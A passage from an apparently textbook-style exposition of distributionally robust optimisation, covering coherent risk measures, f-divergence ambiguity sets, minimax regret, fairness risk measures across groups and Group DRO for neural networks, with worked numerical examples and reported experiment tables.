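In finance, subadditivity means that the risk of two combined portfolios is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. It matters for a learner because, together with positive homogeneity, it makes the risk measure convex.

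For bounded losses, a risk measure is coherent if and only if it is the worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. The "if" direction holds because every expectation satisfies the axioms, and taking the maximum preserves them. For subadditivity, under the distribution that is worst for $X + Y$, the expectation of $X$ is at most $\mathcal{R}(X)$ and the expectation of $Y$ is at most $\mathcal{R}(Y)$.

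Royset derives the other direction from convex analysis. Under mild technical conditions, a convex function is the upper envelope of the affine functions that lie below it. Positive homogeneity removes their constant terms, which leaves weighted sums of the losses. Translation equivariance makes the weights sum to 1, and monotonicity makes them non-negative, so they form a probability distribution.

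For CVaR at fraction $a$, the set contains every distribution that raises no example's weight by more than a factor of $1/a$. With ten losses and $a = 0.2$, the factor is 5, so a weight can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. Against model A, the opponent puts 0.5 on the loss of 11 and 0.5 on losses of 1, which again gives 6.0. Duchi and Namkoong describe the same set as all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $a$ of the whole. CVaR at 0.2 is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every subpopulation of at least a fifth, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

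Some of the earlier criteria do not correspond to any ambiguity set. Value at risk is not subadditive. The tilted risk $R_t$ is not positively homogeneous, since doubling the losses changes how it ranks models. But it is closely related to the KL ball. If we apply the general duality formula for f-divergence balls, the worst case over a KL ball of radius $\rho$ becomes

$$\min_{t > 0} \left\{ R_t(h) + \frac{\rho}{t} \right\}.$$

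At $\rho = \log(1/a)$ this is the upper bound on CVaR from the previous section, with the best choice of $t$. The bound holds because a distribution whose weight ratios never exceed $1/a$ has a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/a)$. The KL ball also contains distributions with larger ratios, which is why the bound for model A was 9.65 when its CVaR was 6.0.

### The chi-square ball and the standard deviation

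The worst case over a chi-square ball has a simple formula when the radius is small. Write $\bar\ell$ for the mean of the $n$ losses and $s$ for their standard deviation. The ratios $r_i$ average 1, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \ell_i = \bar\ell + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - 1)(\ell_i - \bar\ell).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the root mean square of $r_i - 1$ times the root mean square of $\ell_i - \bar\ell$. A ball of radius $\rho$ limits the first factor to $\sqrt{2\rho}$, and the second is $s$. The opponent reaches this limit by choosing

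$$r_i = 1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s},$$

and the worst case is then $\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\, s$.

Model A's losses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. At $\rho = 1/8$ we have $\sqrt{2\rho} = 0.5$, so its worst case is $2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$. The opponent reaches this value by multiplying the weight of each small loss by 0.83 and that of the large loss by 2.5. Model B's loss is always 2.2, so its worst case is also 2.2. DRO selects Model B because its worst case is lower.

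The formula is valid only while all the ratios are non-negative. For model A this means $\sqrt{2\rho} \le 3$, or $\rho \le 4.5$. At that radius, the opponent puts all the weight on the loss of 11, and increasing the radius has no further effect. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation keeps rising past 11, the largest loss of any example. Like the variance penalty in the previous section, it is not monotone. DRO avoids this defect because the opponent cannot use negative weights.

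*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses this result to replace a standard-deviation penalty with a convex objective. Penalising the standard deviation directly can create local minima even when every loss is convex. The worst-case average over a chi-square ball stays convex because it is a maximum of convex functions. With a radius of $\rho/n$ and losses in a range of width $M$, it differs from the penalised mean by at most $2M\rho/n$.

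Here the ball shrinks as the sample grows, so the target is still the ordinary expected risk and only the estimator has changed. If two models have the same mean loss on the sample, the one whose losses have lower variance is the safer choice. In one constructed problem, this estimator's excess risk fell in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for ERM. But in classical problems where the model is correct, the variance penalty introduces a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$.

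### Guarantees when the ball does not shrink

Protecting against a real shift requires a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. The target is then the worst-case risk over the ball around the true training distribution. The 2018 paper considers a family of divergences in which $f(r)$ grows like $r^k$, with $k > 1$. A smaller $k$ penalises large weight ratios less, so at a given radius the worst-case distribution can concentrate more on rare examples.

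The learner does not need to simulate the opponent. Duchi and Namkoong reduce the worst-case risk to

$$\min_{\lambda} \left\{ \lambda + c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h; Z) - \lambda]_+^{k_*}\Big)^{1/k_*} \right\},$$

where $k_* = k/(k-1)$ and $c = (1 + k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. With $k_* = 1$ and $c = 1/a$, this would be the threshold formula for CVaR. The chi-square ball has $k_* = 2$, so it squares the excess over the threshold. For model A at $\rho = 1/8$, the best threshold is $-4$, which lies below all the losses, so every example keeps some weight.

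For bounded losses, the learner's excess worst-case risk shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the chi-square ball, this is the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. At $k = 1.5$ it is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Duchi and Namkoong also proved that no method can improve on these rates in general. The worst-case risk can depend heavily on an event so rare that a moderate-sized sample may not include it.

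### Experiments with f-divergence balls

Duchi and Namkoong first trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated points and tested them after rotating the true boundary between the classes. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation. The ranking reversed as the rotation grew, and the model trained with $k = 1.5$ had the lowest loss under large rotations. A half turn exactly reverses the labelling rule, so the robust model's advantage there probably comes from less confident scores rather than a better boundary.

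For a more realistic test, they trained classifiers on 60,000 digits, most of them handwritten, and replaced between 0% and 10% with typewritten ones. The learner did not know which were which. The test errors on typewritten digits, in per cent, were:

| Typewritten share in training | ERM, all digits | DRO, all digits | ERM, digit 9 | DRO, digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
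| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. The overall gain was smallest when the training data had no typewritten digits, and in that case DRO did worse than ERM on the digit 6 (38.39% error against 35.63%). We should expect this when the ball can only reweight the sample, because the opponent had no typewritten digits to put weight on.

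In a regression on crime rates in 2,118 communities, DRO had a much smaller maximum error than several standard forms of regularised regression, and a similar or slightly higher median error. The last experiment was to recognise 120 breeds of dog. For the hardest breed, the DRO model's top five guesses included the correct breed 17% of the time, compared with 3% for ERM. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%. Protection against a worst case doesn't explain a better average, and Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO also acted as a regulariser, reducing overfitting.

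### Whether real shifts lie in the set

In these experiments the researchers knew roughly what the shift would be, but a designer usually doesn't. Duchi and Namkoong regard the general choice of $f$ and radius as an open question, but offer a heuristic. The designer sorts the training examples by their answers, splits them into five groups, and holds out a fifth of each group. The designer then chooses the $f$ and radius that give the smallest loss on the worst held-out group. This works to the extent that differences within the training data resemble the future shift.

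*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss on the actual test distribution and shows how a poor choice of radius worsens the bound. For ERM, the bound contains $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions. For DRO, it contains $L$ times the distance from the test distribution to the nearest point of the ball, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. Enlarging the ball therefore helps until it reaches the test distribution, and after that it only increases the penalty.

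By their analysis, DRO is the better choice when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. Under robust satisficing, the designer sets an acceptable expected loss, and the learner minimises how fast the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. In a simulated supply network with rising demand, robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when initial stock was cheap and the designer had greatly underestimated the rise in demand.

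Evidence from natural shifts is less favourable to DRO. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied tabular data, such as census records, with shifts between places, periods or populations. It found that the type of model and how it was tuned affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. An earlier version of the study examined 169 pairs of training and test populations between which performance dropped significantly. In 80% of them, the drop was mainly caused by a change in how the answer depends on the inputs, for example when people with the same education and job earn different amounts in different states.

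A ball around the joint distribution of inputs and answers can contain changes of this kind, but it also contains many others. The opponent picks the most damaging one, which may not resemble the change that occurs. Duchi and Namkoong suspected the same problem with the typewritten digits, where some of the gains were weak.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared robust learners with ordinary baselines on a wide range of tabular tasks. Its results suggest that improving accuracy on the training distribution is likely to also improve accuracy under shift. A methodological commentary, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), still lists how to design ambiguity sets that are meaningful in practice as an open problem.

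### Noisy regions and minimax regret

Even if the ball contains the right distribution, the worst case may be a different distribution because its answers are hard to predict. No model can reduce the resulting losses much, yet they can determine which model DRO selects.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example. The task is to estimate a mean under squared error. Under distribution $P_1$ the observation is always 0.1, and under $P_2$ it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between the estimates 0.3 and 0.6:

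| Estimate | Risk under $P_1$ | Risk under $P_2$ | Regret under $P_1$ | Regret under $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO picks 0.6, because its larger risk is 0.26 and not 0.29. But 0.25 of the risk under $P_2$ is the variance of a coin toss, which no estimate can remove. To gain 0.03 there, DRO accepts an extra 0.21 under $P_1$. (Corrupted records can attract the opponent in the same way, since they also tend to have large losses.)

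The last two columns suggest a remedy. Regret is a model's risk under a distribution minus the smallest risk that any model in the class attains there. Minimax regret optimisation replaces the risk in the game with the regret:

$$\min_{h \in H} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q\, \ell(h; Z) - \min_{h' \in H} \mathbb{E}_Q\, \ell(h'; Z) \right\}.$$

It picks 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03.

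Agarwal and Zhang prove that if no weight ratio exceeds $B$, the largest regret of the learned model is within about $B/\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest possible. For squared error and a convex model class, the gap can shrink as fast as $B/n$ if some model has almost no regret under any of the distributions. DRO has no such advantage under the same conditions, and in some problems its worst-case risk converges no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

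When the set is a finite list of distributions, each a reweighting of the training data, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the best model for each distribution on the list, and record its risk.
2. Give all the distributions equal weight.
3. Fit a model to the weighted mixture.
4. Multiply each distribution's weight by an exponential of the new model's regret there, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and return to step 3.

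The learner then randomises among the models from step 3. Each round takes one ordinary weighted fit, but the total work grows in proportion to the length of the list.

Minimax regret is not always better than DRO. Agarwal and Zhang also describe three models with risks of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + $\varepsilon$, 0.4) under two distributions, for a tiny $\varepsilon$. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 + $\varepsilon$, so minimax regret picks the second model. DRO picks the third, which is nearly as good under the first distribution and far better under the second. Minimax regret's choice also depends on a model that neither criterion selects, whereas deleting a model that DRO rejects never changes DRO's choice. If we delete the first model, the largest regret is still 0.5 for the second but only $\varepsilon$ for the third, so minimax regret switches to the third.

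Noise does not always mislead DRO. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model is correct and the noise at every input is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimise the worst-case squared error over every f-divergence ball. This holds even if some inputs are much noisier than others. The conflict arises when no single model is best everywhere.

### Restricting the set

The other way to make the objective less pessimistic is to restrict the opponent, by letting the distribution of inputs change while keeping the distribution of answers for each input fixed. The opponent can then favour inputs whose answers are noisy, but not the individual examples on which the noise happened to be large. This restriction makes the computation harder, because the convenient formulas for f-divergence balls rely on reweighting inputs and answers together. It also rules out the changes that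 caused most of the performance drops in the tabular study.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) defines the set of distributions with a few parameters that describe how chosen parts of the data-generating process may change. The method looks for the worst such change for an already trained model, so it is a test rather than a training objective. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) looks for the worst case among distributions that a generative model can produce. Unlike the distributions in an f-divergence ball, these can include examples outside the training sample, while staying consistent with the training distribution. If the designer can name the groups that matter, the set can contain one distribution per group, which gives Group DRO.

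## Fair distribution of losses across groups

A learner can aggregate losses in two stages, first averaging them within each group and then combining the group risks into a single number. Group DRO is an extreme case that uses only the largest group risk. Weighting each group risk by the group's share of the population gives the expected risk again, so research on fairness has looked for other ways to combine them.

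### One example, three criteria

Throughout this section, suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%. Model A has a risk of 0.10 for the large group and 0.50 for the small one, and model B has risks of 0.18 and 0.20.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 0.14 | 0.182 |
| CVaR at fraction 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Largest group risk | 0.50 | 0.20 |

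CVaR here ranks people by their group's risk. Under model A, the worst-off fifth of the population contains the whole small group and an equal number of people from the large group, so CVaR is 0.30, the average of 0.50 and 0.10. Model B has the lower CVaR for every worst-off fraction below 0.475.

Averaging within groups before taking the CVaR makes a difference. If the risks are error rates, CVaR at 0.2 over individual losses is 0.70 for A and 0.91 for B, so it selects A, as the mean does.

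### Axioms for combining group risks

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, define a perfectly fair model as one with the same risk for every group. A learner can rarely achieve this exactly, so they look for rules that keep the group risks both small and similar. They call a rule a fairness risk measure if it is coherent (monotone, translation equivariant, positively homogeneous and subadditive), meets a technical condition that avoids problems with limits, and has two further properties:

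- Aversity: the combined risk is greater than the mean whenever the group risks differ.
- Law invariance: only the distribution of the group risks matters, so two groups of equal size can swap risks without changing the result.

For groups, subadditivity means that splitting the population into finer parts cannot reduce the measured total risk. Williamson and Menon consider positive homogeneity desirable but not essential. Aversity rules out the ordinary mean, and under law invariance no named group can receive special treatment. Every fairness risk measure is the mean plus a penalty for deviation. For CVaR at 0.2, model A has a mean of 0.14 and a penalty of 0.16, while model B has a mean of 0.182 and a penalty of 0.008.

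Williamson and Menon propose CVaR of the group risks as a training objective. The earlier threshold formula still applies, but the learner compares each group's average loss with the threshold and disregards the groups below it. The objective ranges from the largest group risk, which they connect with John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, to the average group risk, which they connect with John Harsanyi's impartial observer. If every person is a separate group, the objective becomes the average top-k loss.

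Their formula for a finite sample gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. With two groups, CVaR at any fraction up to one half is then the larger of the two group risks. CVaR is more useful when there are many groups, because it can take several badly served groups into account. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies it to gaps between groups for this reason, as a more lenient test than the largest gap. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives generalisation bounds for a family of subgroup objectives that includes CVaR.

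In small experiments for their 2019 paper, Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers on a synthetic dataset and on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive feature. They tried nine fractions on 100 random splits of the data. As they put more emphasis on the worse-off group, classification error rose and the difference between the groups' true positive rates shrank. The true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable true label whom the classifier labels correctly. On the one split where they compared the trade-offs, their method was competitive with an existing one that imposes fairness as a constraint.

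### When nobody has recorded the groups

A speech recogniser may work badly for some accents, and its developers may not know which users have them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average risk that coexists with a high risk for a small group. The paper argues that retraining can make the disparity worse. Users whom the model serves badly stop using it, so the next training set contains fewer examples from their group, and the next model may serve those who remain even less well.

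In their model, the expected number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$n_k^{(t+1)} = n_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k,$$

where $b_k$ is the number of new users and $\nu$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises.

Suppose that in each round a fraction $1 - R_k$ of group $k$'s users stay and $b_k$ new users join, with 900 joining the large group and 100 the small one. Each group's size settles at $b_k / R_k$, where departures equal arrivals. Under model A the groups settle at 9,000 and 200 users, so the small group's share falls from 10% to 2.2% even if nobody retrains the model. Model A's average risk falls from 0.14 to 0.109, but only because the people it served badly have left. Under model B the groups settle at 5,000 and 500 users, and the small group keeps a share of 9.1%.

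ERM can come to favour one group even when the groups start out equal in size. Hashimoto and colleagues consider estimating a mean under squared error when half the users have the value −1 and half have the value 1. In each round, a fraction $e^{-R}$ of a group with average loss $R$ stays. The estimate 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. Suppose one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other is 1% below. The estimate moves 0.01 towards the larger group, whose loss falls to about 0.98, so about 2% more of its members stay. Together with the original 1% surplus, this makes about 3%, which is multiplied by $e^{-1}$ to give a surplus of 1.10% in the next round. ERM therefore amplifies the imbalance by about a tenth in every round, and the estimate drifts towards one of the groups.

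Their remedy is DRO over a chi-square ball, which, like CVaR, can bound the risk of every sufficiently large group without group labels. If a group's share is at least $\alpha$, its weight ratios $r$ average 1 and are at most $1/\alpha$, so the mean of $r^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$. A ball of radius $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha - 1)$ therefore contains every such group. Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger radius that grows like $1/\alpha^2$, which gives a valid but looser bound when $\alpha$ is below one half. They also prove that no group's share falls below $\alpha$ if the worst-case risk stays low enough in every round, but this condition is hard to verify in practice.

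The tightness of the bound depends on how losses vary within groups. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the radius is 4.5. If everyone in a group has the same loss, the bound is exact, at 0.50 for model A and 0.20 for model B. But if the risks are error rates, the opponent can put all the weight on people the model misclassifies, so the bound is 1 for both models.

In a simulation with two groups, a single linear boundary could classify both accurately, but the best boundary for one group alone was right only half the time on the other. Under empirical risk minimisation, one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs. Distributionally robust optimisation kept that group's accuracy at about 80%, and at about 75% even when the minority was 1% of users.

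In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They used ERM for five and DRO for the other five, and varied the mix of dialects. They then asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rate the system from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it. When they fed the answers into the retention model, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse. The feedback loop was simulated, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

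Hashimoto and colleagues consider distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The people with high losses whom DRO protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. An adversary can also plant outliers that look like a badly served minority.

### Harm that helps nobody

A common objection to equalising risks is that it can mean "levelling down", or making some groups worse off without helping others. For example, raising the large group's risk under model A from 0.10 to 0.50 would make the groups' risks equal without making anyone better off.

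Some penalties reward levelling down, which means raising one group's risk without lowering another's. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a model's score is its mean group risk plus twice the standard deviation, with lower scores being better. A model with group risks of 0 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.3, while one with risks of 0.2 and 0.2 gets 0.2. The standard-deviation penalty is convex but not monotone, although Williamson and Menon exclude it from their fairness risk measures on the grounds that it is not convex. Monotone criteria never reward levelling down, but they can be indifferent to it. For example, the largest group risk is 0.2 for both models.

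In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) consider only Pareto-efficient models. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Among these, they choose the model whose highest group risk is lowest. Call that risk $m$. Any model with equal group risks must give every group a risk of at least $m$. No group's risk exceeds $m$ under the chosen model, so every group does at least as well as it would under equality. If policy requires equal risks, one can worsen the chosen model's predictions for the better-off groups until their risks reach $m$. Martinez and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether to do this.

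Gaps in loss between groups can remain because some groups' answers are harder to predict from the available inputs. In that case, better inputs may help more than a different objective.

If the models and losses are convex, every Pareto-efficient model minimises some weighted sum of the group risks. The algorithm searches for the right weights by repeatedly fitting a model and moving weight towards the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest maximum group risk found so far. It needs group labels for training but not for prediction.

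Martinez and colleagues tested it on predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, with shares from 0.4% to 57%. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | All patients | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
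| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Most of the improvement for the worst group came from sampling the groups equally. Equalising the accuracies afterwards narrowed the gap between groups by almost six percentage points, but overall accuracy fell and the worst group's accuracy did not improve, as the objection describes.

Pareto efficiency does not determine how much one group should give up for another. For every 100 people in the population, replacing model A with B adds a total of 7.2 units of loss to the large group and removes 3.0 from the small group, yet both models may be Pareto-efficient. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the worst group's risk is open to the same criticisms as Rawls's theory, including that it is extremely risk-averse. Harsanyi instead proposed adding up everyone's welfare, with diminishing returns.

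### Fairness of decisions

Some fairness criteria concern decisions rather than losses. Demographic parity, for example, requires a classifier to make favourable decisions at the same rate in every group. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan. A classifier that predicts repayment perfectly approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. It also has zero loss for everyone, so every monotone aggregation of non-negative losses ranks it at least as high as any other model. Changing the aggregation therefore cannot rank a model with equal approval rates above this one.

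Group risks also don't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose each of two groups has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants, and a model's only mistakes are rejecting ten qualified applicants in the first group and accepting ten unqualified ones in the second. Both error rates are 10%, but the model accepts 40 people from the first group and 60 from the second. We can detect this difference by splitting each group by true label, as Martinez and colleagues did with patients who died and patients who survived. If the error rates for each true label are equal across groups, the model satisfies equalised odds, a standard criterion that requires equal true positive and false positive rates.

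Any comparison of losses across groups relies on the recorded labels. If past discrimination affected those labels, a model with small and equal losses can reproduce it. Martinez and colleagues explicitly restrict their method to labels that are free of discrimination.

### Risk measures in several layers

The rules so far average the losses within each group, but one can also apply a risk measure within groups. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), for example, optimises CVaR separately for each of two groups of applicants. A systemic risk measure computes the risk of each part of a system and then applies another risk measure to the results. If all the measures are coherent, so is the combination. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (Almen and Dentcheva, 2025) uses this approach to allocate disaster relief among areas. *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*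 (Dentcheva and Tian, 2025) applies it to classification, with the classes as the parts, and reports that its advantage over minimising expected loss grew with the number of classes.

One of their aggregators adds a penalty for above-average risks:

$$\bar R + \kappa \sum_g p_g\, [R_g - \bar R]_+, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1,$$

where $\bar R$ is the population-weighted mean. This is a mild correction. Even at $\kappa = 1$ it gives 0.176 for model A and 0.184 for B, so A still wins. The penalty has the same effect as raising the small group's weight from 0.10 to 0.19, and it can never more than double a group's weight.

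Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use three layers. The inner one summarises the losses within each combination of true class and sensitive group, the middle one combines the groups within each class, and the outer one combines the classes. They tested the method on Adult and on data about public health insurance, where they trained on California and tested on eight states, including California. The table gives the smallest true positive rate of any group divided by the largest, averaged over 100 runs, so 1 means equality:

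| Data and groups | Plain linear classifier | Covariance constraint | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex (2 groups) | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.953 |
| Adult, race (3 groups) | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.876 |
| Insurance, race (5 groups) | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.819 |
| Insurance, sex and race (10 groups) | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.665 |

The difference from the covariance constraint in the first row is not statistically significant. When Dentcheva and Tian flipped the recorded sex of 20% of the training examples, the ratio for three layers fell only to 0.946. The ratio for a method that directly constrains the groups' true positive rates fell from 0.939 to 0.903. With ten groups in the insurance data, that method's ratio was only 0.530, lower than the plain classifier's, possibly because it overfitted rates estimated from very few people.

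The effect on classification quality varied by state. In the experiment with ten groups, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same as the plain classifier's (0.669 against 0.670). The score was higher in five states but fell from 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas and by less in Florida and Georgia. An index of inequality within groups improved by about 3% to 11% across the experiments on sex and race, whereas the methods that impose constraints made it slightly worse.

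Comparing groups produced only some of the gains. On Adult, strengthening the middle layer's penalty from 0 to 1 raised the ratio for race from 0.764 to 0.839. On the insurance data it had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the outer layer, which balances the two outcomes. A classifier that predicts coverage more often can raise every group's true positive rate, which brings the ratio closer to 1 even if the differences between groups stay the same. Reweighting the two outcomes in the plain classifier might therefore achieve some of the same gain, but Dentcheva and Tian did not include that comparison.

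## Worst-group training of neural networks and language models

Many of the fairness experiments used linear classifiers, which usually cannot fit every training example. Large neural networks often fit them all, which brings every group's training loss close to zero, so minimising the largest loss achieves little. The network may still do badly on new examples from a small group.

### The Group DRO algorithm

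Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for applying Group DRO, which minimises the largest group risk, to neural networks. The learner keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
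2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$ and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.10 and 0.50, as under model A in the previous section. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the second group's weight is $e^{4} \approx 55$ times the first's after 1,000 draws from each group. In practice, the growing weight makes the model improve on the second group, which narrows the gap between the two losses.

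An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group currently had the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that, for convex losses, the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. A pass through the data with their version takes less than 5% longer than with ordinary training.

### Results with and without strong regularisation

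Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the answer. Each combination of answer and attribute is a group. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a sentence that follows from the other.

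They started from standard pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and compared three ways of training them. One used the usual settings and continued until the network fitted the training data. Another added a much stronger penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The third, early stopping, ended after one pass through the images or three through the sentences. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

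| Dataset and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
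| MultiNLI, usual | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. With these settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting the training data too closely, forces a choice about which examples to fit. ERM gave up the small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, its training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. So regularisation made ERM worse for the worst group and Group DRO better. (Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.)

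Small groups are also easier to overfit. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

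The groups used in group DRO do not have to be exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, the training groups were defined using lipstick labels instead of gender labels, along with four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

### Why reweighting stops mattering

If every training loss is zero, every weighted average of the losses is zero too, so the many networks that fit the data perfectly all have the same weighted loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, the weights also do not affect which of these networks training reaches.

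Their result covers any method that gives each training example a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and then takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. The weights can be fixed or can depend on the current losses, so the definition includes ERM, giving small groups more weight, Group DRO, and DRO methods that reweight the sample. For a linear model with squared error, a step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\langle \theta^{(t)}, x_i \rangle - y_i\right) x_i.$$

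Suppose the model has more parameters than there are examples and the inputs are linearly independent. The argument is then short:

1. Whatever the weights, each step adds a combination of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the parameters.
2. The total change in the parameters therefore always lies in the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the inputs.
3. Exactly one change in that space fits all $n$ answers.
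4. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must end up at that solution.

For example, suppose a model has three parameters that start at zero and is trained on two examples. The input $(1, 0, 0)$ has the answer 1, and the input $(0, 1, 0)$ has the answer 2. Training never changes the third parameter, and the parameters end at $(1, 2, 0)$. Putting 99% of the weight on the second example makes the second parameter converge sooner, but the parameters still end at $(1, 2, 0)$.

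The logistic loss, common in classification, has no finite minimum, so the parameters of a linear model keep growing. Their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin, which leaves the most room between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The weights do not affect this margin as long as they all stay positive.

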